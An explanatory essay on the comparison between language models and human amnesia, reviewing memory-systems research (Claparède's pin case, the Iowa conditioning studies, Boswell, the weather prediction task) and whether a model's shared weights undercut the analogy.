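# The amnesia analogy for language models and the problem of shared weights

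## What the analogy says and what it assumes

Amnesia is a loss of memory, usually after a brain injury or illness, that leaves much else in the mind intact. A person with severe amnesia can talk, reason and describe a childhood home, but forget a visitor within minutes. Some people with amnesia also keep feelings, preferences and habits whose origins they cannot recall. Engineers and researchers have compared large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to people with amnesia. The models hold a great deal of knowledge and have fairly steady ways of responding, but have no memory of acquiring either. Whether the comparison explains anything about the models depends on why the feelings survive in people with amnesia.

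In the most famous case, from 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked an amnesic woman as he shook hers. Later she refused to shake his hand, though she had no memory of the prick. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on the subject, reports that she explained her refusal with a general claim, that everyone knows people sometimes hide pins in their hands, instead of a memory of being pricked.

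The story is weak evidence, and accounts of it differ. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, a review of memory loss without evident brain damage, calls it anecdotal and says the refusal came the next day. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) says "some time later", describes reluctance where others describe refusal, and only presumes where the damage in the woman's brain lay. But there are other cases like it. *Implicit Memory* (Schacter, 1987), a history of the field, recounts an earlier one from the Russian physician Sergei Korsakoff, who had given a patient electric shocks. The patient did not remember them, but when he was shown the box that held the apparatus, he remarked that Korsakoff had probably come to electrify him. More recent work on profound amnesia, which *Like a rolling stone* surveys for psychotherapists,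 also finds that patients can learn the emotional value of new experiences and act on it.

According to the analogy, a language model may reliably decline some kind of request, or favor a cautious tone, yet have no record of the training that produced the tendency. If a user asks why, the model can generate a plausible, general reason, much as Claparède's patient did.

### Two uses of the analogy

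People who call language models amnesic often mean that the models don't retain what they learn from one conversation to the next. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, made this comparison in a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He observed that a human coworker learns about an organization over months, consolidates that knowledge during sleep and becomes an expert. A language model doesn't, because its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed and its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) starts empty in the next conversation. Karpathy recommended two films about people who cannot form lasting memories, *Memento* and *50 First Dates*. *TransformerFAM* (2024), which proposed a model with a longer working memory, had already used *Memento* to make the same point.

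This condition is called anterograde amnesia. The patient keeps old memories but forms no new lasting ones after its onset. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) applies the term to models that perform the tasks they learned in training but cannot keep acquiring abilities after release. Chatbot makers have added memory features, and in a post that Latent Space reprinted, Karpathy called ChatGPT's memory feature a first, primitive mitigation. Notes that a program saves and puts back into the context window do not change the weights; they serve as external reminders, roughly like the hero's tattoos in *Memento*.

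Claparède's patient was already amnesic when he pricked her, yet the prick changed how she behaved afterwards. This use of the analogy leaves that out. Schacter cites another severely amnesic patient who learned to program a small computer, though at each session he could not remember ever having worked on one. A model with fixed weights and an empty context window carries over neither wariness nor skill from earlier conversations, so it retains less than either patient did.

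The other use of the analogy concerns training itself, and the discussion from here on is about that use. Training leaves a model with dispositions, or stable tendencies to prefer, avoid or respond in a certain way, but with no recollection of the episodes that formed them. This pattern does look like the pin case. *Memory and Brain Systems* (Squire, 2009) gives the example of a child who is knocked down by a large dog and still fears dogs decades later, but experiences the fear as a personality trait rather than a memory.

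This second comparison, however, assumes that the model once had a record of the training episode and lost it, and it may never have had one. A patient may have lost a record she once had. Claparède's patient presumably at least knew about the pin while it was hurting her, since amnesia of this kind usually spares memory over a few seconds. Each step of training changes a model's weights a little, but nothing in the procedure records that the step took place. If the training texts included the developer's own papers, the model may be able to state facts about its training, but only as a person states their date of birth, having learned it from others rather than remembering it.

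People can also remember a fact without remembering the episode in which they learned it. In an experiment by Schacter and two colleagues, amnesic patients learned invented information, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, but could not remember that anyone had just told them. This is normal for a language model, which can name the capital of France without any trace of having read it in a particular text. So "the model has amnesia" might mean that it lacks memories of episodes, which is true of every standard model, or that someone has removed facts from it in an experiment. Only such an experiment can show whether dispositions survive a loss of facts.

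### Where a brain and a language model keep what they learn

The usual explanation of preserved feeling in people begins with the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. Together with the cortex next to it, the hippocampus supports declarative memory, the memory for facts and events that a person can state. In Squire's account, the hippocampus works with the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, while a memory is new, but changes in the neocortex gradually make the memory stable without the hippocampus. Damage to the hippocampus therefore tends to prevent new memories and destroy recent ones, but spare those from long ago.

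The amygdala, a small almond-shaped cluster of cells just in front of the hippocampus, supports much of emotional learning. In the standard experiment, called fear conditioning, a rat hears a tone and receives a shock to the feet, and afterwards the tone alone makes it react with fear. Signals about the tone and the shock are thought to meet in the amygdala, which then triggers the bodily signs of fear through its connections to other brain areas. The striatum, deeper in the forebrain, supports habits, which are learned gradually through trial and error with feedback. Each of these is a memory system as the term is used here, meaning a part of the brain that supports one kind of learning and that an injury can damage while leaving other memory systems intact.

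According to the textbook chapter *Memory Systems*, a memory consists mainly of subtle changes among synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, spread over several brain areas. By that description, a brain learns somewhat like an artificial neural network, which also learns by changing the strength of many connections.

In a network those strengths are the weights, or parameters. Nobody writes them by hand. As Karpathy explains, engineers choose the data and run an optimizer, a program that finds the numbers. For a language model the basic exercise is to predict the next piece of text. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error, the loss L, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. The optimizer works out how L would change if each weight w were slightly larger, and moves every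 weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The term ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the step size. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39. Training repeats this update over a very large amount of text.

Developers then train the model further on examples of the replies they want, or reward the better of several replies. This training usually changes the same weights as the earlier training, using the same kind of update rule. An example that teaches a capital city and one that teaches politeness may each change millions of weights, many of them the same, and no weight is labeled as being for geography or for manners.

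A standard language model does have parts. It is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers of two main kinds. Attention layers move information between words. For example, in "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention can carry information from "trophy" to "it". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then transform the information at each word separately. Training sets the weights in both kinds of layer.

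*Language Models Need Sleep* maps these parts onto human memory. Information that attention picks up from the current context corresponds to short-term memory, while the MLP layers and the fixed projection weights hold memories of the distant past, from before the end of pre-training. This mapping is reasonable for Karpathy's use of the analogy, but it doesn't fit the pin case because it divides memory by age. Claparède's patient kept a feeling but lost a fact of the same age, and the split between context and weights can't represent that difference.

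### Dissociation and double dissociation

To find out whether two abilities depend on different parts of a system, researchers damage or alter the system and see which abilities suffer. In a dissociation, the intervention impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, one intervention impairs ability A and spares B, while another impairs B and spares A. The scores below are invented and are out of 100.

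| Condition | Recall of facts | Learned fear |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 90 | 90 |
| Damage to part X | 30 | 88 |
| Damage to part Y | 89 | 25 |

The first two rows show a dissociation, but it could arise because recalling a fact is more fragile than fear, so that moderate damage anywhere would harm recall first. In the last row, damage to Y harms fear and leaves recall unchanged, so a difference in fragility can't explain both results. Researchers still dispute whether the two results together prove that there are separate systems, and work with simulated networks has sharpened that dispute.

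The skeptic's reply has a long history in amnesia research. Korsakoff thought his patients kept memory traces that were strong enough to influence behavior but too weak to reach consciousness. On that view, a single memory store is enough, with a higher threshold for recollection than for everything else. Schacter rejects this idea because, in experiments, some learning conditions greatly affect conscious recall but not the indirect effects of memory, and performance on the two kinds of test is often statistically independent. If both depended on the strength of a single trace, they should rise and fall together.

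### The objection from shared weights

With this in place, the main objection to the analogy can be set out in numbered steps.

1. In amnesia, feelings and habits survive the loss of factual memory because separate memory systems support them, and the damage reached one system and missed another.
2. A standard language model has one set of weights, which stores both its facts and its dispositions.
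3. So the explanation of what survives in patients does not transfer to language models.

Premise 1 has strong support today, but Claparède explained his own case differently. He thought that the memory trace was still there but had become disconnected from the patient's ego, her sense of herself as the person to whom things had happened. The English translation, "Recognition and 'me-ness'", appears in Rapaport's *Organization and pathology of thought* (1951). Because his theory attributed the amnesia to blocked access, it did not need a second memory store.

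In 1987 it was still an open question whether explicit and implicit memory were separate systems. Schacter took care not to assume an answer when he defined explicit memory as involving conscious recollection and implicit memory as showing only in performance. He compared three families of theory. In the first, a recent experience briefly activates knowledge that the person already had. In the second, tests of explicit and implicit memory use the same new memories but call on different mental processes. The third posits multiple systems. None of them accounted for all the findings. The multiple-systems view explained very well why amnesic patients learn motor skills, but it had trouble with the patients who learned about Bob Hope's father, because learning new facts was supposed to depend on the damaged system.

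In a 2009 review, Squire reported that theories giving the hippocampus a role mainly in retrieval had been "largely abandoned", and that memory "is composed of multiple systems" with different anatomy. He is a leading advocate of that view and calls the review a personal one. Still, a good deal of localized evidence had accumulated by then, and premise 1 is a fair statement of the standard explanation.

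This does not mean that feeling always survives the loss of memory. H.M., the most closely studied amnesic patient, lost the inner part of both temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes his unease during a hospital stay, when he vaguely knew that his mother was ill. The unease faded almost as fast as the knowledge. His surgeon had also removed most of the amygdala, so the separate-systems account can explain his case, but it is still a reason not to treat the pin case as the rule.

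Premise 1 does not obviously cover cases of amnesia without evident brain damage. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* mentions a man of 58 who had lost his past and had difficulty recognizing food by sight and taste, but still disliked coffee and tomatoes. His dislikes survived without any known injury that spared one brain structure and destroyed another. Another patient, a heavy smoker, lost his memory and identity and stopped smoking at once.

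Premise 2 correctly describes how engineers build and store a standard model, though it is false for some experimental models that add a separate memory for facts. It leaves open whether different weights serve different functions. A single set of weights might contain some groups that matter mostly for facts and others that matter mostly for dispositions, without anyone having planned it.

The conclusion therefore removes only one reason to expect a model's dispositions to survive the loss of its facts. It is not a reason to expect the dispositions to be lost too, and they could still survive for some other reason.

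### What would count as a counterpart

Much of the disagreement over the analogy arises because people don't state what a model would need to have for the analogy to hold. The most demanding requirement is a separate physical part, such as a database or a dedicated block of weights, that an engineer could remove. The shared-weights objection applies fully to this requirement, because a standard model has no part built to hold only facts or only dispositions.

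A weaker standard requires only that factual recall and dispositions be separable within shared weights. A model meets it if some intervention, perhaps a change to a scattered subset of the weights, reduces factual recall and leaves dispositions intact, even though nothing in the design marks a boundary between them. Only experiments can establish this, and a convincing one would also show the reverse, with dispositions changed and recall intact. If the two are separable, the human explanation applies in part to the model, though the separation would come from training and not from anatomy.

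The least demanding standard is similar behavior. Like the woman with the pricked hand, the model shows a steady preference and cannot report where it came from. Any ordinary model meets this standard, so the comparison comes readily to mind but predicts little. Two systems can behave alike for unrelated reasons, so we can't infer from the resemblance what would happen if someone removed the model's facts.

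Telling kinds of amnesia apart requires asking the same two questions of every case, human or artificial. The first is what was lost and what was kept. In the pin case, the patient lost the recollection of an event but kept a disposition. The second is whether the memory was erased or is still stored but can't be retrieved. Claparède believed that his patient's memory was still stored. On Squire's account, a lasting record of the event probably never formed. Recovery can settle the question, because a memory that returns must have been stored, but there was no such recovery in the case of Claparède's patient. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes a case where there was. W.J. lost her memory for personal events after a head injury and later regained it, so the injury had only blocked her access. She judged her own character traits consistently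 during the amnesia and after it.

The remaining question is whether the spared ability was a skill or a disposition. In 1845 the British physician Robert Dunn described a woman who became amnesic after nearly drowning. She learned to make dresses during her illness, and each morning began a new one unless someone put the unfinished dress in front of her. She had acquired a skill, an ability to carry out a procedure on new material, whereas refusing a handshake is a disposition. Amnesia researchers often group the two together because neither requires recollection, but in a language model one may well survive without the other. A model that still reasons correctly after losing many of its facts has kept a skill, and that alone is no evidence that its values or character would survive the same loss.

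## Emotional learning after damage to the hippocampus or amygdala

If the hippocampus supports memory for facts and the amygdala supports learned fear, a patient without a working hippocampus should react to a warning signal but be unable to say what it warns of. Damage to the amygdala should leave a patient knowing what the signal means but not reacting to it. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995) looked for both patterns in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge relative to the amygdala*.

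### Three patients and a loud horn

The study included three patients. One, known in the literature as S.M., had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition, but her hippocampus was intact. Another had damage to the hippocampus on both sides and an intact amygdala. The third had damage to both structures on both sides.

The experimenters showed colored slides and sounded a very loud horn after only one of the colors. In another version, they used tones instead of slides. The horn makes almost anyone sweat a little, and after conditioning the color alone does too. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and electrodes can detect this change, which researchers call a skin conductance response. The experimenters used this response to measure emotional learning. To measure factual learning, they asked the patients which colors or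 tones had come up and which of them the horn had followed.

| Damage on both sides | Skin conductance response to the paired color or tone | Knowledge of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala only | Not acquired | Acquired |
| Hippocampus only | Acquired | Not acquired |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | Not acquired | Not acquired |

S.M. could say which color went with the horn, but her skin did not respond to that color. It did respond to the horn itself, so her sweat glands and the nerves that drive them were working. She lacked the learned emotional link between the color and the noise. The patient with hippocampal damage had this link but did not know about it. This is a double dissociation, so the two results can't both be explained by one kind of learning being more fragile than the other.

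Each row of the table describes only one person. Skin conductance varies a good deal between people and fades as they get used to a stimulus, so one patient's flat record is weak evidence. In *Impaired fear conditioning following unilateral temporal lobectomy in humans*, LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues (1995) tested a group of people after surgeons had removed part of one temporal lobe, and found weaker conditioning than in comparison participants. Differences in memory for the facts of the experiment did not explain the result. But this operation usually removes tissue from both the amygdala and the hippocampus, so the study could not separate the effects of the two structures as the Iowa study had.

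It is hard to say whether the missing facts were erased or were stored but not retrievable. Bechara and colleagues write that the patient with hippocampal damage "failed to acquire" them, which suggests that no lasting record formed. But the questions were asked after the slides, so the answers can't show whether the patient never learned a fact or knew it for half a minute and then lost it. This uncertainty matters in the dispute over awareness, discussed below.

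### Feelings that outlasted the films

In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), also at Iowa, studied feelings that patients can report rather than conditioned sweating. Their five patients had severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain.

On one day the patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips, and on another day funny ones. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* lists a funeral from *Steel Magnolias* among the sad scenes and practical jokes from *America's Funniest Home Videos* among the happy ones. The patients rated their feelings before the clips and three times afterwards: within 5 minutes, after 10 to 20 minutes and after 20 to 30 minutes, according to NEJM Clinician. The patients also took a memory test 5 to 10 minutes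 after the clips ended, which included verbal questions and picture recognition.

On the memory test, healthy comparison participants remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, and some patients remembered none. The patients' feelings lasted longer than their memories. One patient, Am1, cried for several minutes over the sad clips and later could not recall any details of them, but she was still sad well over half an hour afterwards. Sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the comparison group, while happiness lasted about as long in both.

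Feinstein suggested that the sadness persisted because the patients did not know its cause. Someone who knows that a film caused a feeling can put it aside. Another patient, Am2, told the researchers that she accepts good feelings without worrying about them, but when she is very sad she has to find out why. Merel Kindt, who studies fear memory, pointed out that the team could have tested this explanation by telling participants why they felt sad, and was disappointed that they hadn't. With so few patients, the difference between sadness and happiness could also be due to chance.

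The main finding also holds in a larger group. *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* describes 20 patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine, usually after years of heavy drinking, and 20 healthy controls. Both groups listened to four stories, each written to evoke anger, fear, sadness or happiness. Half an hour later, the patients' memory of the stories was severely impaired, but they re-experienced the emotions about as strongly as the controls did. Korsakoff syndrome mainly damages the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, which are connected to the hippocampus, so the effect can follow damage to more than one part of the brain.

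In a release carried by Medical Xpress (2010), Feinstein warned that routine neglect in a nursing home may leave a patient with a memory disorder sad and lonely even though the patient can't remember why.

### A lingering mood and a learned preference

The film experiments do not show that the patients learned anything. A mood is a present state of the brain and body, and it can outlast its cause. Am1 may have stayed sad continuously after the films, in which case nothing had to bring the sadness back.

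A learned preference, by contrast, has to last through periods when someone feels nothing in particular, then return when they encounter a certain person or thing. To demonstrate one, a researcher must wait until any mood has passed and then present that person or thing alongside alternatives.

This difference matters for the analogy because a language model's dispositions are more like learned preferences than moods. They persist in the weights between conversations and affect the model's responses to relevant requests. A standard model has no continuing state in which a mood from training could persist. So the film study, though striking evidence about people, is less relevant to the analogy than experiments on preferences.

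Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985) reported two such experiments in *Do Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome Patients Acquire Affective Reactions?* In the first, they played unfamiliar Korean melodies to patients with Korsakoff syndrome and to comparison participants, and later mixed these melodies with new ones. People tend to prefer tunes they have heard before. The patients showed this preference too, although they were much worse than the comparison group at recognizing which melodies they had heard.

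In the second experiment, participants saw photographs of two men and learned a short biography of each, one describing a good man and the other a bad one. About three weeks later, the patients could recall almost nothing of the biographies, but they preferred the man with the good biography more than three-quarters of the time. The comparison participants, who remembered more, had a stronger preference. Johnson and colleagues inferred that amnesia spares emotional reactions to the extent that they come from perceiving something, such as a tune, and does more harm to reactions that depend on thinking over what one has learned.

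### Boswell and the kind staff member

The patient known as Boswell is harder to explain. Herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, had destroyed the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides, along with neighboring cortex and much of the front of the temporal lobes. He could not learn to recognize anyone he met after the illness, even people who had cared for him for years. But the staff noticed that he went to some of them and not others when he wanted a cigarette or coffee.

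Tranel and Damasio (1993) tested this observation in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*. Over several days, Boswell repeatedly met three people. One was always kind, gave him treats and granted his requests. Another behaved neutrally. The third gave him tedious tests and refused his requests. Antonio Damasio later retold the experiment in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), calling the patient David. In that account, an attractive young woman, whose company he would normally have enjoyed, played the unpleasant role.

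The researchers then showed Boswell sets of four photographs. Each set had a photograph of one of the three people and photographs of three strangers. They asked whom he would go to for help, or which person was his friend. According to Damasio's book, he chose the kind person more than 80% of the time, the neutral person about as often as chance would predict (25%), and the unpleasant one almost never. He could not say anything about any of them. Because he had spent time with all three, familiarity can't explain this result, though it might explain a preference for old melodies.

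Tranel and Damasio argue that only a patient with amnesia this severe can provide such a demonstration, because factual memory will contaminate the result in people who can still learn some facts. This is a fair criticism of the experiment with the two biographies. Some of those patients may have remembered a little of the story without being able to report it when asked, and even that would be enough to influence a choice between two faces.

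Boswell's injury destroyed both the hippocampus and the amygdala, which makes his case convincing but hard for the standard account to explain. That account attributes preserved feeling to an injury that damages the hippocampus but spares the amygdala. The third patient in the horn experiment had also lost both structures and learned nothing on either measure, whereas Boswell developed likes and dislikes. Tranel and Damasio conclude that this kind of learning does not require the hippocampus, the amygdala, the adjacent cortex or the higher-order cortex at the front of the temporal lobe. Which structure is responsible remains unidentified by this finding.

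The two Iowa results are compatible if conditioned sweating and choosing a friend depend on different structures. The horn experiment measured a bodily reaction to a signal for an unpleasant noise, while the experiment with Boswell measured his choices after several days of rewards and frustrations. Those choices may have depended on the striatum, which supports gradual learning from feedback. Boswell could still learn new motor skills, which suggests that his striatum was working.

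If researchers can posit another memory system whenever an ability survives unexpectedly, the separate-systems explanation becomes hard to refute. This solution also leaves open the rival idea that a single network could lose facts and keep preferences without being divided into systems. Boswell's case is strong evidence that preferences can form and last without factual memory, but it does little to show that the amygdala is always the reason.

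### Whether conditioning requires awareness

Some psychologists doubt that anyone acquires a conditioned response without knowing what predicts what, which poses a different challenge to the horn experiment. In their view, a participant learns a proposition, such as "this color means the horn is coming", and sweats because of it. Hopkins, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning*, distinguish two versions of this single-process view. In the strong version, a person must be able to state the relationship before the conditioned response can appear. In the weak version, one learning process produces both the knowledge and the response. In both versions, nobody should show the response without the knowledge. Dual-process theorists hold that the knowledge and the response can develop independently.

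S.M.'s result is not a serious problem for the single-process view. She learned the proposition, and her injury may have prevented it from affecting her sweat glands. Kindt found something similar in healthy volunteers who took the drug propranolol after learning to associate pictures of spiders with electric shocks. They still expected a shock when they saw the picture, but they were no longer afraid. These results show only that knowledge is not sufficient for fear. Only fear without knowledge would challenge the single-process view, so the relevant case is the patient with hippocampal damage.

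In several experiments on healthy people, only the participants who could identify the dangerous signal showed conditioning. Other experiments seem to show conditioning without awareness, but critics object to the measures of awareness. Researchers often used a questionnaire at the end of the session, when participants might have forgotten a relationship that was clear during the trials. Lovibond and Shanks (2002) took this skeptical view in a review, *The Role of Awareness in Pavlovian Conditioning*.

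The objection is more serious for a patient with amnesia than for a student, because rapid forgetting is the patient's main symptom. The patient with hippocampal damage could have noticed during the session that the horn followed a certain color, sweated in anticipation, and forgotten the connection before being questioned. To respond consistently, however, the patient would have had to remember the connection while other colors appeared, or work it out again each time. That seems unlikely, but the questions at the end could not rule it out. Asking for a prediction at every slide would have been a better test.

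Hopkins and colleagues did ask for a prediction on every trial, though with healthy students. Twenty participants repeatedly viewed a picture of a kitchen that contained a pot, a clock, a magnet and a toy, each in two versions. For half of the participants, one version of the pot always came with a shock and the other never did. For the rest, the same was true of the toy. Over 32 trials, the students turned a dial between 0 (certain that no shock would come) and 100 (certain that one would). The researchers could tell from the dial on which trial each student worked out the rule.

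Before the students had worked it out, they looked disproportionately at the object that mattered, and their eye movements differed between its dangerous and safe versions. This is evidence of learning before awareness, although gaze is an indirect measure of fear. A student who is beginning to suspect the pot might look at it for several trials before being confident enough to turn the dial. The researchers had expected skin conductance and pupil size to reveal early learning too, but they based their conclusion on the eye movements.

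*Working Memory and Fear Conditioning* (Carter, Hofstötter and colleagues, 2003) used distraction instead. Students heard a sound that predicted a shock while they watched a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever a digit matched the one two places earlier. They still became conditioned when there was only one sound and the shock came at its end, but not when three seconds of silence separated the sound from the shock or when they had to distinguish a dangerous sound from a safe one. Telling students in advance that the sound predicted the shock restored learning across the silent gap if the digit task was very easy, but not if it was hard.

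These results suggest that the simplest kind of conditioning needs little attention and more complicated kinds need a lot. They are weaker evidence that conditioning can occur without awareness. In the experiments with two sounds, the distracted students still averaged 13.4 out of 17 on a questionnaire about the relationship, compared with 15.2 for the others, so most of them knew a lot about it. Each group also had only four or six students.

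According to research that Carter and colleagues cite, conditioning depends on the hippocampus only when a gap separates the two stimuli. If the horn had sounded several seconds after the slide disappeared, the patient with hippocampal damage might not have learned the response. The patient may therefore have kept only one simple form of fear learning.

Plog, Antov and colleagues (2022) tested whether improving people's knowledge of what predicts an unpleasant event would also strengthen their conditioning. In *Phase-Synchronized Stimulus Presentation Augments Contingency Knowledge and Affective Evaluation*, 40 students saw striped patterns at five angles, one of which always came with a burst of loud noise. The patterns and the noise both pulsed four times a second, in step for half of the students and out of step for the rest. The synchronized group learned the relationship between the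 patterns and the noise better, but their conditioned skin response was no stronger.

Anyone who holds that one process produces both factual knowledge and the skin conductance response has to explain why better knowledge did not bring a stronger response. However, the study tested 40 students and skin conductance is a noisy measure, so it may have missed a difference. The synchronized students also distinguished the patterns more sharply when rating how pleasant and how arousing the patterns were. These emotional judgments changed along with factual knowledge while sweating did not, so anyone who divides memory into facts and feelings has to decide which category the ratings belong in.

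The dual-process view still seems the better supported of the two, mainly because of the patient studies, which Hopkins and colleagues also count among the best evidence for it. But the evidence for conditioning without awareness is weaker than the usual account of amnesia implies, and nobody measured what the most important patient knew at the moments when it mattered.

### How much depends on the amygdala

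Later work with S.M. has narrowed the amygdala's role. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* describes a study in which researchers tried to induce several emotions in her, and only fear appeared to be impaired. Fear was later found to be partly preserved in people with this kind of damage. When three patients without a working amygdala on either side inhaled carbon dioxide, all of them had panic attacks.

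The researchers who ran the carbon dioxide experiment offered more than one explanation. Sights and sounds may cause fear only through the amygdala, while a threat from inside the body, such as the feeling of suffocation, reaches awareness by another route. The amygdala may also normally help to restrain fear. On either explanation, the amygdala can't be the only place where the brain produces fear, let alone emotion in general.

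In the film study, Feinstein and colleagues showed that sadness can outlast the memory of its cause, but they did not establish which part of the brain sustained the sadness. If S.M. can feel sad without an amygdala, then lingering sadness in patients with hippocampal damage is not evidence that the amygdala was responsible.

McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that an injury to one brain region often cuts its connections to others, which makes it hard to isolate what each region does. They still think testing patients is worthwhile, because people with damage in different places behave differently and consistent patterns emerge across many studies. By that standard, the amygdala's role in conditioned responses to sights and sounds is fairly well established, because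 the evidence from S.M., the surgical patients and laboratory animals is consistent.

The evidence that lasting emotional tendencies depend on the amygdala is much weaker. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* also cites a study by Anderson and Phelps in which people with amygdala damage did not differ from healthy controls in their everyday feelings or in dispositional affect, a person's general tendency toward pleasant or unpleasant emotions. This tendency is closer to what people mean by a language model's character than a sweating palm is. It may have formed before the injury and come to depend on other parts of the brain, much as old facts can survive damage to the hippocampus.

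## Habit learning and the striatum

Boswell had no working hippocampus or amygdala but still learned whom to approach for a cigarette, which left the striatum as a candidate for supporting that learning. Much of the evidence that people can learn through the striatum without remembering that they did so comes from the weather prediction task, a computer game.

The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Parkinson's disease disrupts their supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Patients with the disease therefore show how people learn when the striatum is impaired but the hippocampus is largely intact. Patients with amnesia have the opposite impairment, with a damaged hippocampus and a largely intact striatum.

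### Forecasting the weather from four cards

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, compared amnesic patients with Parkinson's patients who did not have dementia, using a game now known as the weather prediction task. Each trial shows one, two or three of four cards with geometric shapes on them. Without being told what the cards mean, the player answers "rain" or "sun" and then sees the actual weather.

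The cards are only partly reliable. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for* describes a version in which one card goes with rain on 75% of its trials and another on 57%, while the other two favor sun to the same degrees. If the strong rain card and the weak sun card appear together, the first alone gives odds of rain of 3 to 1 and the second about 0.75 to 1. Multiplying these, as if the cards were independent evidence, gives odds of roughly 2.3 to 1, or a 69% chance of rain. The best answer is "rain", but on about three in ten such trials the screen will show sun and a player who gave that answer will seem to have been wrong. Researchers therefore usually score the more likely answer as correct, regardless of the weather shown.

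Remembering any one trial is therefore little help. In an earlier study, *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck (1994) used three tasks of this kind. The amnesic patients improved from 50% correct (chance) to about 65%, at the same rate as healthy people.

In the 1996 study, the amnesic patients again learned normally, at least over the first 50 trials, but did very badly when questioned about the session afterwards. The patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session well but failed to learn the task. Knowlton and colleagues concluded from this double dissociation that the two diseases had damaged separate learning systems that normally work in parallel.

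In the studies that *Probabilistic categorization* (Meeter, Radics and colleagues, 2007) reviewed, patients with Parkinson's disease learned more slowly than healthy people but did better than chance, so "failed to learn" is a little strong. Patients with Huntington's disease, which also damages the striatum, do poorly on the task too, according to *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*. This makes it less likely that a feature of Parkinson's disease other than striatal damage explains the result.

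### Eight pairs of objects

Healthy people rarely show habit learning by itself, because they try to memorize whatever is in front of them. The university press release *Habit Leads To Learning, New VA/UCSD Study Shows* (Franz, 2005) quotes Squire as saying that habit is poorly understood in people "because our declarative memory is so dominant". Knowlton told the Daily Bruin (1998) that researchers were trying to teach amnesic patients through their intact habit system, but that people find it hard to trust a gut feeling over conscious memory.

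Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005) avoided the problem by testing two patients who had almost no declarative memory. Both had extensive damage to the medial temporal lobes, the region that contains the hippocampus. They repeatedly saw the same eight pairs of objects, and one object in each pair was always the correct choice. Amnesic patients in earlier studies had practiced similar lists for several days and learned poorly. These two practiced for many weeks and slowly mastered the task, but at the start of each session they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects. Their lack of any apparent recollection after so much practice suggests that no record of the sessions had formed, though it can't rule out a record that they could not retrieve.

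The researchers then put all 16 objects out together and asked the patients to sort the right ones from the wrong ones. BioEd Online's *Humans learn without explicit thought* reports that the patients couldn't, although they had learned to pick the right ones when the same objects were shown in pairs.

### Why rigidity counts as a mark of habit

A person who knows that a cup is the right choice can use that fact to pick it up, sort it or tell someone else about it. A habit, on the usual theory, is a link between a situation and a response. Training had linked seeing two particular objects side by side with reaching for one of them. A table with 16 objects was a different situation, so the link did not help.

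In another test, animal researchers train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat keeps pressing, they call the behavior a habit, because the food's value to the rat no longer controls it.

Amnesic patients can also be rigid when the rules change. In *Distinct Hippocampal and Basal Ganglia Contributions to Probabilistic Learning and Reversal*, Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2009) used a simulated slot machine that showed three pictures. Each picture predicted black or white coins correctly 80% of the time. After 100 trials, the researchers reversed every prediction without warning. Nine amnesic patients and 13 patients with Parkinson's disease had not differed significantly from healthy people in learning the original rule. By the end of another 100 trials, most of the amnesic patients were still giving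 the old answers, while most of the patients with Parkinson's disease had started to follow a different picture.

This only partly fits the idea that the amnesic patients relied on habit. A system that learns gradually from feedback should also unlearn gradually, but 100 trials of mostly bad results produced no significant improvement. The simple account also has trouble explaining how the patients with Parkinson's disease learned an easy task from feedback. However, all of them were taking dopamine medication, and their striatum was impaired rather than absent.

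### What players do in the weather game

A player can score fairly well in the weather game without forming a habit, either by memorizing what usually happens when each card appears alone or by adopting a rule such as answering "rain" whenever the card with squares appears. Either method could depend on conscious memory.

Meeter and colleagues looked for signs of such rules in the answers of 30 students who had each played 200 trials. They compared a model in which a player switches abruptly among a limited set of rules with one in which a player gradually adjusts how much each card counts toward rain or sun. The two models predicted the students' next answers about equally well, but neither was very accurate. The gradual model was wrong about 30% of the time. The importance that students gave to the cards jumped more often than it would under gradual learning, which suggests that they used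 rules, although the method of analysis may have created some of the jumps.

Other evidence also suggests that healthy players know what they are doing. Lagnado and colleagues (2006) asked players how much each card mattered, and the players' estimates resembled those the researchers had inferred from their answers. In *Distinguishing the contributions of implicit and explicit processes*, Price tried to disrupt conscious and unconscious learning separately. The change aimed at conscious learning affected performance, but the one aimed at unconscious learning had no effect on accuracy.

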